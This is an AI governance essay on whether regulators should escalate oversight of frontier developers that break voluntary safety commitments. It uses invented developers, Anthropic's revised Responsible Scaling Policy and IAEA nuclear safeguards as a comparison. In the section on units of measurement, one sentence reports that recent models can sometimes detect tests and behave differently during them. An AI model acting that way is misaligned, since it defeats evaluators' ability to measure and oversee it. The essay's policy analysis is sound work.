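A threshold based on dangerous abilities has a different problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding such an ability brings a developer under regulation, developers have an incentive not to look. This is a serious problem for a threshold like the 25 points of uplift, because a developer that expects a bad result can put off the study or keep it too small to be convincing.

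The two approaches can work together. Size would determine which companies have to run the study, and uplift would determine what they have to do afterwards. A large developer then could not avoid those later requirements by choosing not to run the study.

On their own, the two approaches can give opposite results, as three invented developers show:

| Developer | Yearly spending on AI research | Uplift of its best model | Commitment record | Over the 25-point threshold? | Over the $1 billion threshold? |
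|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $2 billion | 15 points | Poor | No | Yes |
| Larkfield's rival | $2 billion | 15 points | Good | No | Yes |
| A small laboratory | $50 million | 30 points | Good | Yes | No |

Small laboratories are the main problem for a threshold based on size. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate those companies. They are more confident about companies that split their spending between subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, because American courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. Larkfield's record makes no difference to either answer.

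### Why the developer still matters

To argue for regulating companies instead of models, Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of dangers that don't come from a model's properties. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet new employees, or secretly abolish an internal safety check. These examples involve careless or dishonest conduct, so they also weaken the claim that identical models are equally dangerous whoever made them.

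Suppose neither Larkfield nor its rival has released its model, and the main danger is theft. If thieves have a 4% chance each year of stealing Larkfield's model and a 1% chance of stealing the rival's, Larkfield's model carries four times the expected harm.

A defender of equal thresholds can reply that the regulator should then inspect both companies' security and act on what it finds. This is right wherever inspection works well, because a company's locks and access logs are better evidence about its security than a promise it broke two years ago.

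The record is more useful where an inspector can't easily check the work, such as in testing for dangerous abilities. The result of an uplift study depends on how hard the testers try to bring out what the model can do. Suppose Larkfield's model has a true uplift of 28 points, but a rushed study finds only 20, so the model appears to the regulator to be safely under the threshold. If Larkfield has cut tests short before, the regulator has good reason to doubt the result.

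It could have an outside laboratory repeat the study. Or, if it thinks careless testing can understate uplift by up to 8 points, it could act on any result of 17 points or more that Larkfield reports itself. Both responses keep the threshold for true uplift at 25 points and only require better evidence from Larkfield.

### Competition and Anthropic's pause commitment

Supporters of uniform rules also argue that if competition causes developers to break their promises, punishing one developer leaves the pressure on all the others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave reasons of this kind when it dropped a central safety commitment in February 2026.

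Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

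Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) describes what the company introduced in the new version:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the company's goals for reducing risk. They are public but not binding, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress. One goal is a way of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do together.
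- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and how far its safeguards reduce it. In some circumstances, outside experts must review them.
- A separate set of recommendations covers the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs. It does not commit to adopting all of these alone.

The company has continued to revise the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

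#### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this reasoning, if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and the world would be no safer.

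According to its announcement, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

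Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that the American government had moved towards competitiveness and growth and that action on safety had been slow. Finally, it said that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

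A promise to pause may also lead a company to assess risk less honestly. If staff know that a result above the threshold would stop the company's work, they are under pressure to find that the model is just below it. A fine for failing to pause would increase that pressure. Unlike the effect that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, this one affects a company that does run the tests, but the remedy is similar, which is to have someone other than the developer decide what the results mean.

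Anthropic's experience is also awkward for supporters of thresholds based on danger. If a rule takes effect at 25 points of uplift, regulators need a study precise enough to distinguish 20 points from 30 before the next model arrives. Without one, they will have to judge what to do about models that might be over the threshold, and equal treatment will depend on how consistently they judge.

#### A rule for everyone

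Suppose a three-month pause costs Larkfield $500 million if its competitors carry on, but only $50 million if they pause too. A large enough fine for breaking its promise could make Larkfield pause alone. It would then lose $500 million, and some of its customers would move to companies that had never promised anything. If the law required all of them to pause, Larkfield would lose $50 million and no company would gain by having promised less. So if developers break their promises because of competition, it makes more sense to require every developer to pause than to penalize the one that broke its promise.

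This is a good argument about promises that are hard to keep, but one reply from supporters of escalation is that competition doesn't explain every broken promise. Anthropic itself found that it could adopt its third level of safeguards on its own and at a reasonable cost, and it activated them in May 2025. Publishing a report on time, or giving outside testers the access they were promised, is much easier than pausing for a long time. When a developer breaks an easy promise that its competitors kept, the lapse is probably evidence about the developer rather than the market.

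A rule that applies to every developer still needs enforcement, because Larkfield has even more to gain by secretly continuing if all its competitors have paused. Equal rules therefore don't remove the case for escalation, but the violations that justify it would be breaches of law rather than broken voluntary commitments.

Anthropic's complaint about slow governments is a reason to doubt that such a rule will come soon, and a rule in one country would not bind competitors elsewhere. A regulator that has only the commitment record to work with may prefer checking a few developers more closely to waiting for a better law, but it should not expect those checks to end the race between developers.

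### Would penalties weaken promises?

If regulators punished Larkfield for breaking its promise of outside testing, its lawyers might word its next promise to say that the company "aims to work with outside experts where appropriate". That would reduce Larkfield's risk of punishment, but the public would know less about what to expect from it.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a specific promise brings a company goodwill worth 3 and a vague one brings 2. The penalty for breaking the specific promise is 10, but nobody can prove that a company broke the vague one.

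Without penalties, every company does better making the specific promise, whether or not it expects to keep it. With penalties, a company with a 20% chance of breaking the specific promise expects a penalty of 2, which leaves it with 1, so it switches to the vague promise. A company with a 5% chance expects a penalty of 0.5 and still makes the specific promise, which is worth 2.5 to it. In this example, companies switch when their chance of breaking the specific promise exceeds 10%.

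The objection is correct that penalties can make promises vaguer. But the companies that switch to vaguer promises are the ones most likely to have broken their word, and the specific promises that remain become more trustworthy. The main loss is that the public may no longer get ambitious promises that companies are unsure they can keep. A company might honestly attempt something difficult with an 80% chance of success, and everyone else might learn a lot from the attempt.

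Penalizing only broken promises could also be unfair, because developers that made no promises would face no penalties. Under such a rule, Larkfield may end up worse off than a company that never promised outside testing and released every model without it.

#### Promises as trials

*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford's newsletter article from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, emphasizes the value of those uncertain attempts. Wildeford thinks that good rules are hard to write before anyone has tried them. As a warning, he cites an American law that was meant to protect the environment but has delayed clean energy projects, sometimes with reviews that take more than four or five years.

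Voluntary measures let companies find out what works before a legislature requires it. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and these practices later became the basis of government rules. He sees AI following a similar path. Individual companies write policies, then companies and governments agree on shared commitments. The practices that work become normal across the industry, and a legislature can then make them compulsory.

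Company safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI reports.

If a voluntary commitment is a trial of a safety measure, punishing failure may be a mistake. A company that tried a new kind of test and had to abandon it has learned something useful to legislators. It is less likely to try again, or to admit what went wrong, if it is fined for the attempt. But legislators can learn from the trial only if someone records the result, so this argument supports keeping a commitment record and giving it to them, even if it also supports keeping the record away from the officials who impose fines.

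Wildeford wants companies to face consequences for breaking their promises. He thinks voluntary commitments work partly because backsliding can bring public anger and government action. He also points out that once a safety practice becomes common, a court may treat it as part of the reasonable care the law expects, so even a voluntary promise may have legal effect.

He also doubts that trials will be enough. Competition pushes companies to cut corners, and they can withdraw a commitment whenever they like. People also have to survive a failure to learn from it. A dam collapse in Pennsylvania in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to write a better rule. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start and that stronger measures will soon be necessary.

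#### Rewards for accepting oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) offers a way to make commitments stricter without making companies afraid to make them. The government would authorise private bodies to certify that frontier developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort lawsuits for damages when customers misused their models.

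Dean Ball doesn't want the law to prescribe safety measures. He prefers rules that set up a process to rules that specify a result, a distinction he borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. AI changes quickly, and he expects people to solve many of its safety problems bit by bit. He would have several private bodies try different standards, with the government overseeing all of them.

If a company like Larkfield can be penalized for breaking a specific promise, it has a reason to replace that promise with a vaguer one. Under Ball's scheme, a vague promise would not earn the legal protection, so the company would have a reason to accept a standard that others can check. If it later fell below that standard, it would presumably lose both its certificate and the legal protection.

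The scheme has weaknesses as a response to a bad record. The developers that most need oversight could decline to join, especially if they think lawsuits are unlikely. Private bodies that compete for customers might also attract them with lenient standards, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

### How to test the discouragement claim

So far, the claim that enforcement weakens promises rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Evidence that appeared to support it would be easy to find. For example, a researcher could notice that companies' promises had become vaguer at about the time regulators began to take commitments seriously.

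But promises also weaken without penalties. Anthropic attributed version 3.0 to ambiguous tests, politics and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, not to fear of penalties. The White House Accord's promise of a board review was vague even though no one had threatened penalties. If fines had started a month before either event, a careless observer would have blamed the fines.

A better test would compare commitments that regulators could enforce with similar ones that they could not. A researcher could, for example, repeat METR's count of the safety frameworks that have conditions for halting development. Suppose that one region starts to fine developers for breaking published commitments, and the number of its developers with a halting condition falls from eight in ten to five within a year. Over the same year, the number in the rest of the world falls from eight in ten to seven.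 The fines would then account for about two of the three conditions lost in that region, because one would probably have disappeared anyway.

With so few developers, a decision by a single company could change the result. Other signs would make it more convincing:

- The same company weakens the promises that regulators can enforce and leaves the rest alone.
- Companies move specific promises out of documents that regulators can enforce and into others that they can't. Anthropic already addresses its legal duties in a separate document, which could have innocent reasons.
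- Promises become more specific again if the government gives up its power to impose fines.

The researcher would also need to look at what companies do. If Larkfield stops promising outside tests but still runs them, enforcement has deprived the public of some information but not much safety. If it also stops running the tests, the objection is much stronger. If the promises get vaguer while the tests improve, enforcement may have done more good than harm.

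### A compulsory minimum

Legislators don't have to wait for that evidence, because they can limit how far companies can cut back on testing. The law could require every large developer to have outside experts test a major model for at least four weeks before release. Larkfield could still promise six weeks. If it feared punishment for breaking that promise, it might go back to promising four, but the law would still require those four weeks.

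This is the best reply to the discouragement objection, but it works only if the law sets some of the frameworks' content. California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company can respond to enforcement by writing a less demanding framework. It could not weaken a four-week minimum set by law.

Regulators could then penalize each violation of the four-week rule more heavily than the last, and no company could avoid the penalties by promising less. If a company broke a promise to do more than the rule requires, the breach would go into the public record and might lead a regulator to ask questions, but the company would not be fined.

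Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible minimum duties without endorsing a particular set. At the mild end, developers would disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they discover. In the middle, they might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors for their riskiest decisions. At the strict end, the government would supervise them as closely as it does nuclear power plants.

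Wildeford's worry about bad rules still applies. A fixed four-week test might be too short for one model and pointless for another, and companies may come to treat the minimum as all that anyone can expect of them. A legislature could reduce the first problem by starting with practices that several developers already follow, since these have at least proved workable. Public records of which companies do more than the minimum would help with the second.

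Supporters of equal thresholds have little reason to object to a minimum, because it applies to every developer. For supporters of escalation, a minimum creates duties whose breach can justify stricter treatment. The two groups could still disagree about how much a broken voluntary promise should count.

### Where the positions divide

Several of the disagreements are about facts:

- How much of the danger comes from a model's abilities, and how much from the way its developer tests and guards it? The more that depends on the developer, the weaker the case for ignoring its conduct.
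- How well can outsiders measure a model's abilities and a company's safeguards? With accurate tests and inspections, a regulator has little need of the record.
- Do developers break promises because of competition or because of how they are run? A comparison of companies that faced similar pressure would help to answer this.
- Can anyone compile a commitment record that is fair to companies that promised different things?
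- Does a poor record predict later lapses, or actual harm?
- Would penalties for broken promises make developers safer, or only make their promises vaguer?
- How soon could governments adopt binding rules, and would the rules reach the competitors that matter?

Others are moral, and better evidence would not settle them:

- Does equal treatment mean the same rules for equally dangerous models, or may a regulator ask more of a company that has given it reasons for distrust?
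- Does a company owe the public anything because of a promise that it was free not to make?
- Is it fair to punish a company that promised and failed while leaving alone one that never promised?
- May a government place new duties on companies that kept their word because others did not?
- Which mistake is worse, delaying a safe model or allowing the release of a dangerous one?

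## How nuclear safeguards set thresholds and respond to broken undertakings

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a version of the question that divides the two sides on AI, which is how much more a regulator may ask of a party it has reason to distrust. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using measures it calls safeguards. Some countries have sent it accurate reports for decades, and a few have hidden entire facilities from it. Writers on AI often propose the agency as a model for an international AI regulator, and Gomes loosely based his three stages of penalties on its practice.

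### The significant quantity

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so they need to know how much missing material would matter. They use a unit called the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
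| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. This amounts to about 42 kg of total uranium at 60% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%.

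The figures allow for losses in processing and manufacture, and they exceed the minimum a bomb can contain. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium is therefore a convention, but inspectors can check material against it by weighing.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and a state empties eight of them. An inspector who checks 25 cans at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty can. Checking eight cans gives about a 50% chance, and checking three gives about 22%. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), its standard criteria use detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. An inspector looking for the same missing 8 kg may therefore open as few as three cans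 or as many as 25, depending on which probability applies.

### Detection-time goals

Inspectors also have to notice a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. The agency estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb:

- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes 7 to 10 days.
- Pure compounds of them, such as plutonium oxide, take one to three weeks.
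- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel takes one to three months.
- Uranium below 20% enrichment takes three to twelve months.

These estimates suppose that the state has already built the factories, tested the process and made every other part of the weapon.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA set three detection goals in the 2001 edition of its glossary: one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for less enriched uranium. Metal takes less than a month to convert, so an inspection could take place on schedule and still come after the conversion is complete.

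### The state-level approach

For a long time, the type of facility largely determined how often inspectors came. The agency's standard criteria, written between 1988 and 1995, list the checks for each kind of plant. They are based on the premise that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else is known about that state. Under the criteria alone, a reactor in Canada would get the same inspections as an identical one in Iran.

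The criteria covered only the places that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency then began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004.

To plan its work in a particular state, the agency lists the technically plausible ways that the state could acquire one significant quantity, without judging whether the state wants a bomb. In the glossary's example, the state removes spent fuel from a declared reactor, separates the plutonium at a declared facility, and turns it into metal at a secret site. The agency sets an objective for each step, such as detecting that fuel is missing, then ranks the objectives and chooses inspections and other measures to meet them.

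Six state-specific factors then help determine what the agency does:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion that the agency has drawn about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional system that keeps account of nuclear material;
- whether the agency can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring;
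- how the state and the agency cooperate;
- the agency's experience of applying safeguards in the state.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used state-specific factors in implementing safeguards (Cooley and Moran, 2018, *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*). A state's past conduct matters mainly through two of them, cooperation and experience. Cooperation covers whether reports are complete and on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and whether the state answers questions about discrepancies. Experience includes unresolved discrepancies and late shipments of samples, but also power cuts and bad weather that stop equipment from working. Both factors can change how often inspectors visit and how thoroughly they check.

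The IAEA limits cooperation to what the state's safeguards agreement specifies, so breaking a political promise made elsewhere is not officially a reason for more inspections. A state can still gain by doing more than it must. For example, if it lets plant operators put the agency's seals on items for shipment, inspectors may need to visit less often. If it cannot accommodate remote monitoring, the agency chooses a different measure.

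#### How the broader conclusion reduces inspections

The largest reduction comes from the "broader conclusion", a finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. To be eligible, a state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which is voluntary and gives inspectors more information and access. The agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden other material or activities. It repeats the assessment every year.

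Once the agency has reached this conclusion, it can inspect certain facilities less than the standard criteria require and may accept a longer detection time. For example, extending the goal for spent fuel from three months to a year could reduce inspections from four visits a year to one. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, reports that around 2019, the broader conclusion applied to 69 of the 183 states with safeguards in force.

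For each state, the agency can set a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The probability and the period can vary between states, but the significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium for all of them. A state that sends its reports late does not have to hold less plutonium as a result. The equivalent for AI would be to check some developers more closely while keeping the same threshold for all of them.

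The approach also starts with strict standard criteria, based on worst-case assumptions about every state's ability to make a weapon, and relaxes them for states that accept more access and pass the assessment. An AI regulator that started with light checks for all developers and added more after each broken promise would do the opposite.

### Why Russia objected

When the agency explained the state-level concept in 2013, several governments had questions, and it held six technical meetings with member states the following year. Russia remained dissatisfied. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) told a symposium in Vienna that the old criteria had been hard to politicize because the amount of material and the type of facility determined the inspections in advance. He feared that inspections tailored to each state could be used to pressure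 some countries and reward others for political loyalty.

Grigory Berdennikov, the Russian ambassador, singled out cooperation and experience as subjective because they depend on the opinion of the agency's staff. He also thought the factor on technical capabilities was so vague that it could include almost anything. The agency had given only examples of what belonged under each factor, and he warned that this left room for changes without the approval of its governing board.

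He also complained about information from third parties, which may be governments, organisations or private individuals. Interested parties could make false allegations to pressure a state, and intelligence services might be tempted to use the inspectors to check their own reports. He wanted the agency to disclose the sources of such information and defend it in open debate, and he wanted the accused state to have a right to reply.

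The IAEA answered that the factors are based on facts and exclude political considerations. It had written guidance for its staff, and a committee reviewed every new approach. Very little of the information it used came from third parties. It also promised that the new approach would not create new legal duties or shift inspections from one group of states to another.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia had its own interests and Western observers thought its interventions were too political for a technical meeting, but its questions were good ones that the agency had to answer. In a May 2026 statement to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Russia still called the state-level approaches "merely an experiment" (Russian Federation, 2026).

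Counting can answer part of this objection, because anyone can verify that a report was 30 days late or that a state refused an inspector a visa. It is harder to settle whether a state was "responsive" to a question, and people who already distrust the state may judge it more harshly. A regulator using AI developers' commitment records would have the same problem. Those records would also be third-party information, since outside groups compile them, and the right of reply that Berdennikov wanted for states would be a sensible protection for companies.

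### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The agency's staff decide how closely to inspect a state, but governments decide what to do about a serious breach. Escalation usually goes as follows:

1. Inspectors find a discrepancy, such as missing material or particles of uranium that do not match the state's declarations. They first check for a mislabelled sample or a laboratory error, then ask the state to explain.
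2. If inspectors conclude that the state has broken its agreement, they report this to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board, made up of 35 member states, can demand that the state correct the problem. It can also find the state in "non-compliance", by a vote if members disagree.
4. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, although the Board has sometimes waited.
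5. The Security Council can make a demand legally binding and impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto.

The IAEA cannot force a state to do anything. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates its accountability as strong, because inspectors can measure material and report to bodies with the power to act, but its ability to correct violations as much weaker. The Security Council may be deadlocked, and a state can leave the NPT at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

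Politicians at the top of this process have discretion that inspectors lack. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. That November the Board, which was also considering Iran's case, expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. There were technical reasons for leniency, since South Korea had cooperated and the amounts were tiny, but it was also an American ally.

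### Iran's voluntary suspension

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. Inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years, in breach of its binding safeguards agreement. In October 2003 Iran told France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend uranium enrichment, and in November 2004 it agreed in Paris to extend the suspension. In that agreement, the European governments recognised the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". Two weeks later the IAEA's Board also described it as voluntary.

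Iran resumed converting uranium, the step before enrichment, in August 2005. In September the Board found by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's past breaches amounted to non-compliance. Iran restarted enrichment work in January 2006. The Board then voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the Security Council.

On 31 July 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1. Acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding measures, it demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related activities. This made the voluntary suspension mandatory. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions in December.

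The Board based its finding on Iran's breaches of the safeguards agreement, not on the end of the suspension. It had known about most of those breaches since 2003 but held back while Iran negotiated and kept its promise. The breaches gave the Board grounds to act, and the broken promise seems to have affected when it did. For an AI developer that has broken a promise but no law, the case is therefore only a partial precedent for turning the promise into a legal duty.

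Politics also affected how the Security Council treated Iran. When the Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium, Japan, Brazil and several European countries were enriching it too, and the Council did not tell them to stop. Iran's long concealment justifies some of the difference, but it is hard to say how much, because Iran was also a rival of the United States, which had a veto.

#### From the 2015 agreement to 2025

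In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits that applied to no other state. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing these limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. By the agency's estimate, it held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025, which is more than ten significant quantities.

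On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Since 2019, Iran had failed to meet its legal duty to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Rost notes that the finding came years after the underlying violations, and he uses the case to show that consequences can come decades after detection.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The Board did not authorise either attack. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russia to the International Organizations*, Ulyanov (2025) blamed the strikes for the grave state of safeguards in Iran. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, so inspectors knew less about its uranium after the strikes than before.

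In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the snapback procedure to restore the earlier UN resolutions. These returned in late September, including resolution 1696, which demands suspension. Iran, Russia and China reject the procedure. Iran Watch reproduces a statement in which a speaker called the European step illegal and cited a joint letter from the Iranian, Russian and Chinese foreign ministers. Governments therefore disagree about which rules bind Iran, even though they all accept the same definition of a significant quantity.

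In another statement published by Iran Watch, the speaker objects that the IAEA's Director General expressed "serious concern" that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium to 60%. The speaker thought the agency should verify where the material was and leave such judgements to others. A report is easier to defend if it separates measurements, such as the 60% enrichment level, from opinions about them, such as the Director General's concern.

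### India's voluntary steps

India never signed the NPT. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Other governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. From 1992 the group's rules required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India, which has a weapons programme, refused to accept them.

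In September 2008 the group exempted India from that condition, citing steps that India had taken voluntarily. India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. It had also tightened its export controls, committed to an additional protocol, and continued the moratorium it had declared after its 1998 nuclear tests.

So a record of voluntary restraint, together with new promises, helped India obtain a more lenient rule. But several facts suggest that politics was also a major reason. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and had agreed in 2005 to seek the exemption, before India had carried out most of these steps. It then pressed reluctant members of the group to agree. The statement also did not provide for the exemption to end automatically if India tested again, though members could call for consultations.

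India, Israel and Pakistan all have agreements that place only particular facilities and materials under safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA found that the safeguarded items in all three remained in peaceful activities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Only India has the exemption. Pakistan's record on exports was much worse than India's, because a network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That difference may explain why India received the exemption and Pakistan didn't, but it doesn't explain why the group relaxed its rule for the country whose test had led governments to form the group.

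The two cases are connected. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi warned that Congress would reject the nuclear deal if India did not vote against Iran at the IAEA. India voted against Iran the following month, as it had in September 2005.

In both cases, governments changed a rule for one country. The Security Council forbade Iran to do something that other states may do, and the suppliers allowed India to buy what their rules would otherwise have denied it. These are the closest nuclear precedents for giving Larkfield its own threshold. Political bodies made both changes after years of bargaining, and the inspectors did not change the significant quantity in either case.

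### Does the comparison work for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many propose something like an IAEA for AI, but most analyses of that idea also stress its limits. The main objections are that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies develop it, and that governments disagree about the risks. Nuclear diplomacy, by contrast, began after everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

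#### The missing kilogram

An AI regulator would need a unit that means roughly the same thing for every developer. One candidate is the 25 points of uplift that Raman and colleagues propose, but measured uplift depends on who takes part in the study and how hard they try. Rost makes the deeper objection that evaluators must be able to understand what an AI model does to test it for dangerous abilities, whereas an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can sometimes detect tests and behave differently during them.

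Defenders of the analogy reply that regulators should measure computing power instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that large training runs are easy to detect and quantify because they need huge data centres and scarce chips. The AI chip supply chain is also easier to control than the nuclear one in some respects. Each nuclear-related good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

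Computing power provides a unit, but not a stable threshold. Research doesn't make plutonium more explosive, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour computing thresholds but acknowledge that such improvements will make any fixed number outdated. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10^25 operations now would need only 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, well below the European threshold.

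Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests to find out when models reach the same performance with less computing power, which would lower it. Belfield says the threshold should rise over time so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. Both positions are reasonable, but the first keeps the level of ability constant, while the second keeps the number of regulated models small. Governments have to choose between these aims before an AI threshold can work like the 8 kg figure.

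#### Software that copies easily

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg. If inspectors find 97 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity. When someone copies a model's weights, the original remains, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

For this reason, supporters of the analogy usually want to control chips rather than models. Hatz cites Baker, who argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance. She also reports that other advocates of controlling chips acknowledge that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel.

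Chip controls are therefore more useful before training than after a leak. Belfield expects that running a model at large scale will also require advanced chips, so the controls may still limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy. They would do little about a small model that runs on ordinary computers.

#### Companies instead of states

The IAEA makes agreements with governments, and governments regulate the companies that run their nuclear plants, so Larkfield's record would have no obvious place among the six factors. It would be more natural for national regulators to supervise the developers and for an international body to check the regulators. Belfield proposes this arrangement, under which only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips.

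This difference may help supporters of escalation. The IAEA needs the Security Council because it deals with sovereign states, which can expel inspectors or leave the treaty. A national regulator could fine Larkfield or stop a release under ordinary law. Larkfield might threaten to move abroad, but it would still need customers and chips. But the regulator would first have to learn what the company was doing, and companies can keep much of their conduct private where no law requires them to declare it.

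#### No treaty

When Iran's voluntary suspension collapsed, the IAEA Board could act on a safeguards agreement that had been in force for decades. Frontier AI has no equivalent treaty, so if a developer breaks a promise made at a summit, an international body has no binding basis for a finding.

Belfield replies that the nuclear system also took decades to build, and that governments could proceed in small steps, starting with national testing institutes and shared safety tests. But according to Rost, the United States revoked its earlier federal safety requirements in January 2025 and withdrew from joint testing commitments, which weakened the international network of institutes that Belfield hoped to build on.

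Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the studies that Hatz reviews, contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to preserve American dominance. The NPT succeeded once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to limit the spread of weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they see a shared benefit in restraint.

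Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts for comparing cases, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they give little support for copying the IAEA's institutions.

#### Relief from a strict default

One part of IAEA practice could work without a treaty or a unit of measurement like the kilogram. Suppose a national law requires every developer above 10^25 operations to undergo four outside evaluations a year, and only one a year after three years without a breach. The regulator could count a good record on earlier voluntary commitments as one of those three years. Larkfield's rival would then qualify for the reduction after two years, and Larkfield after three.

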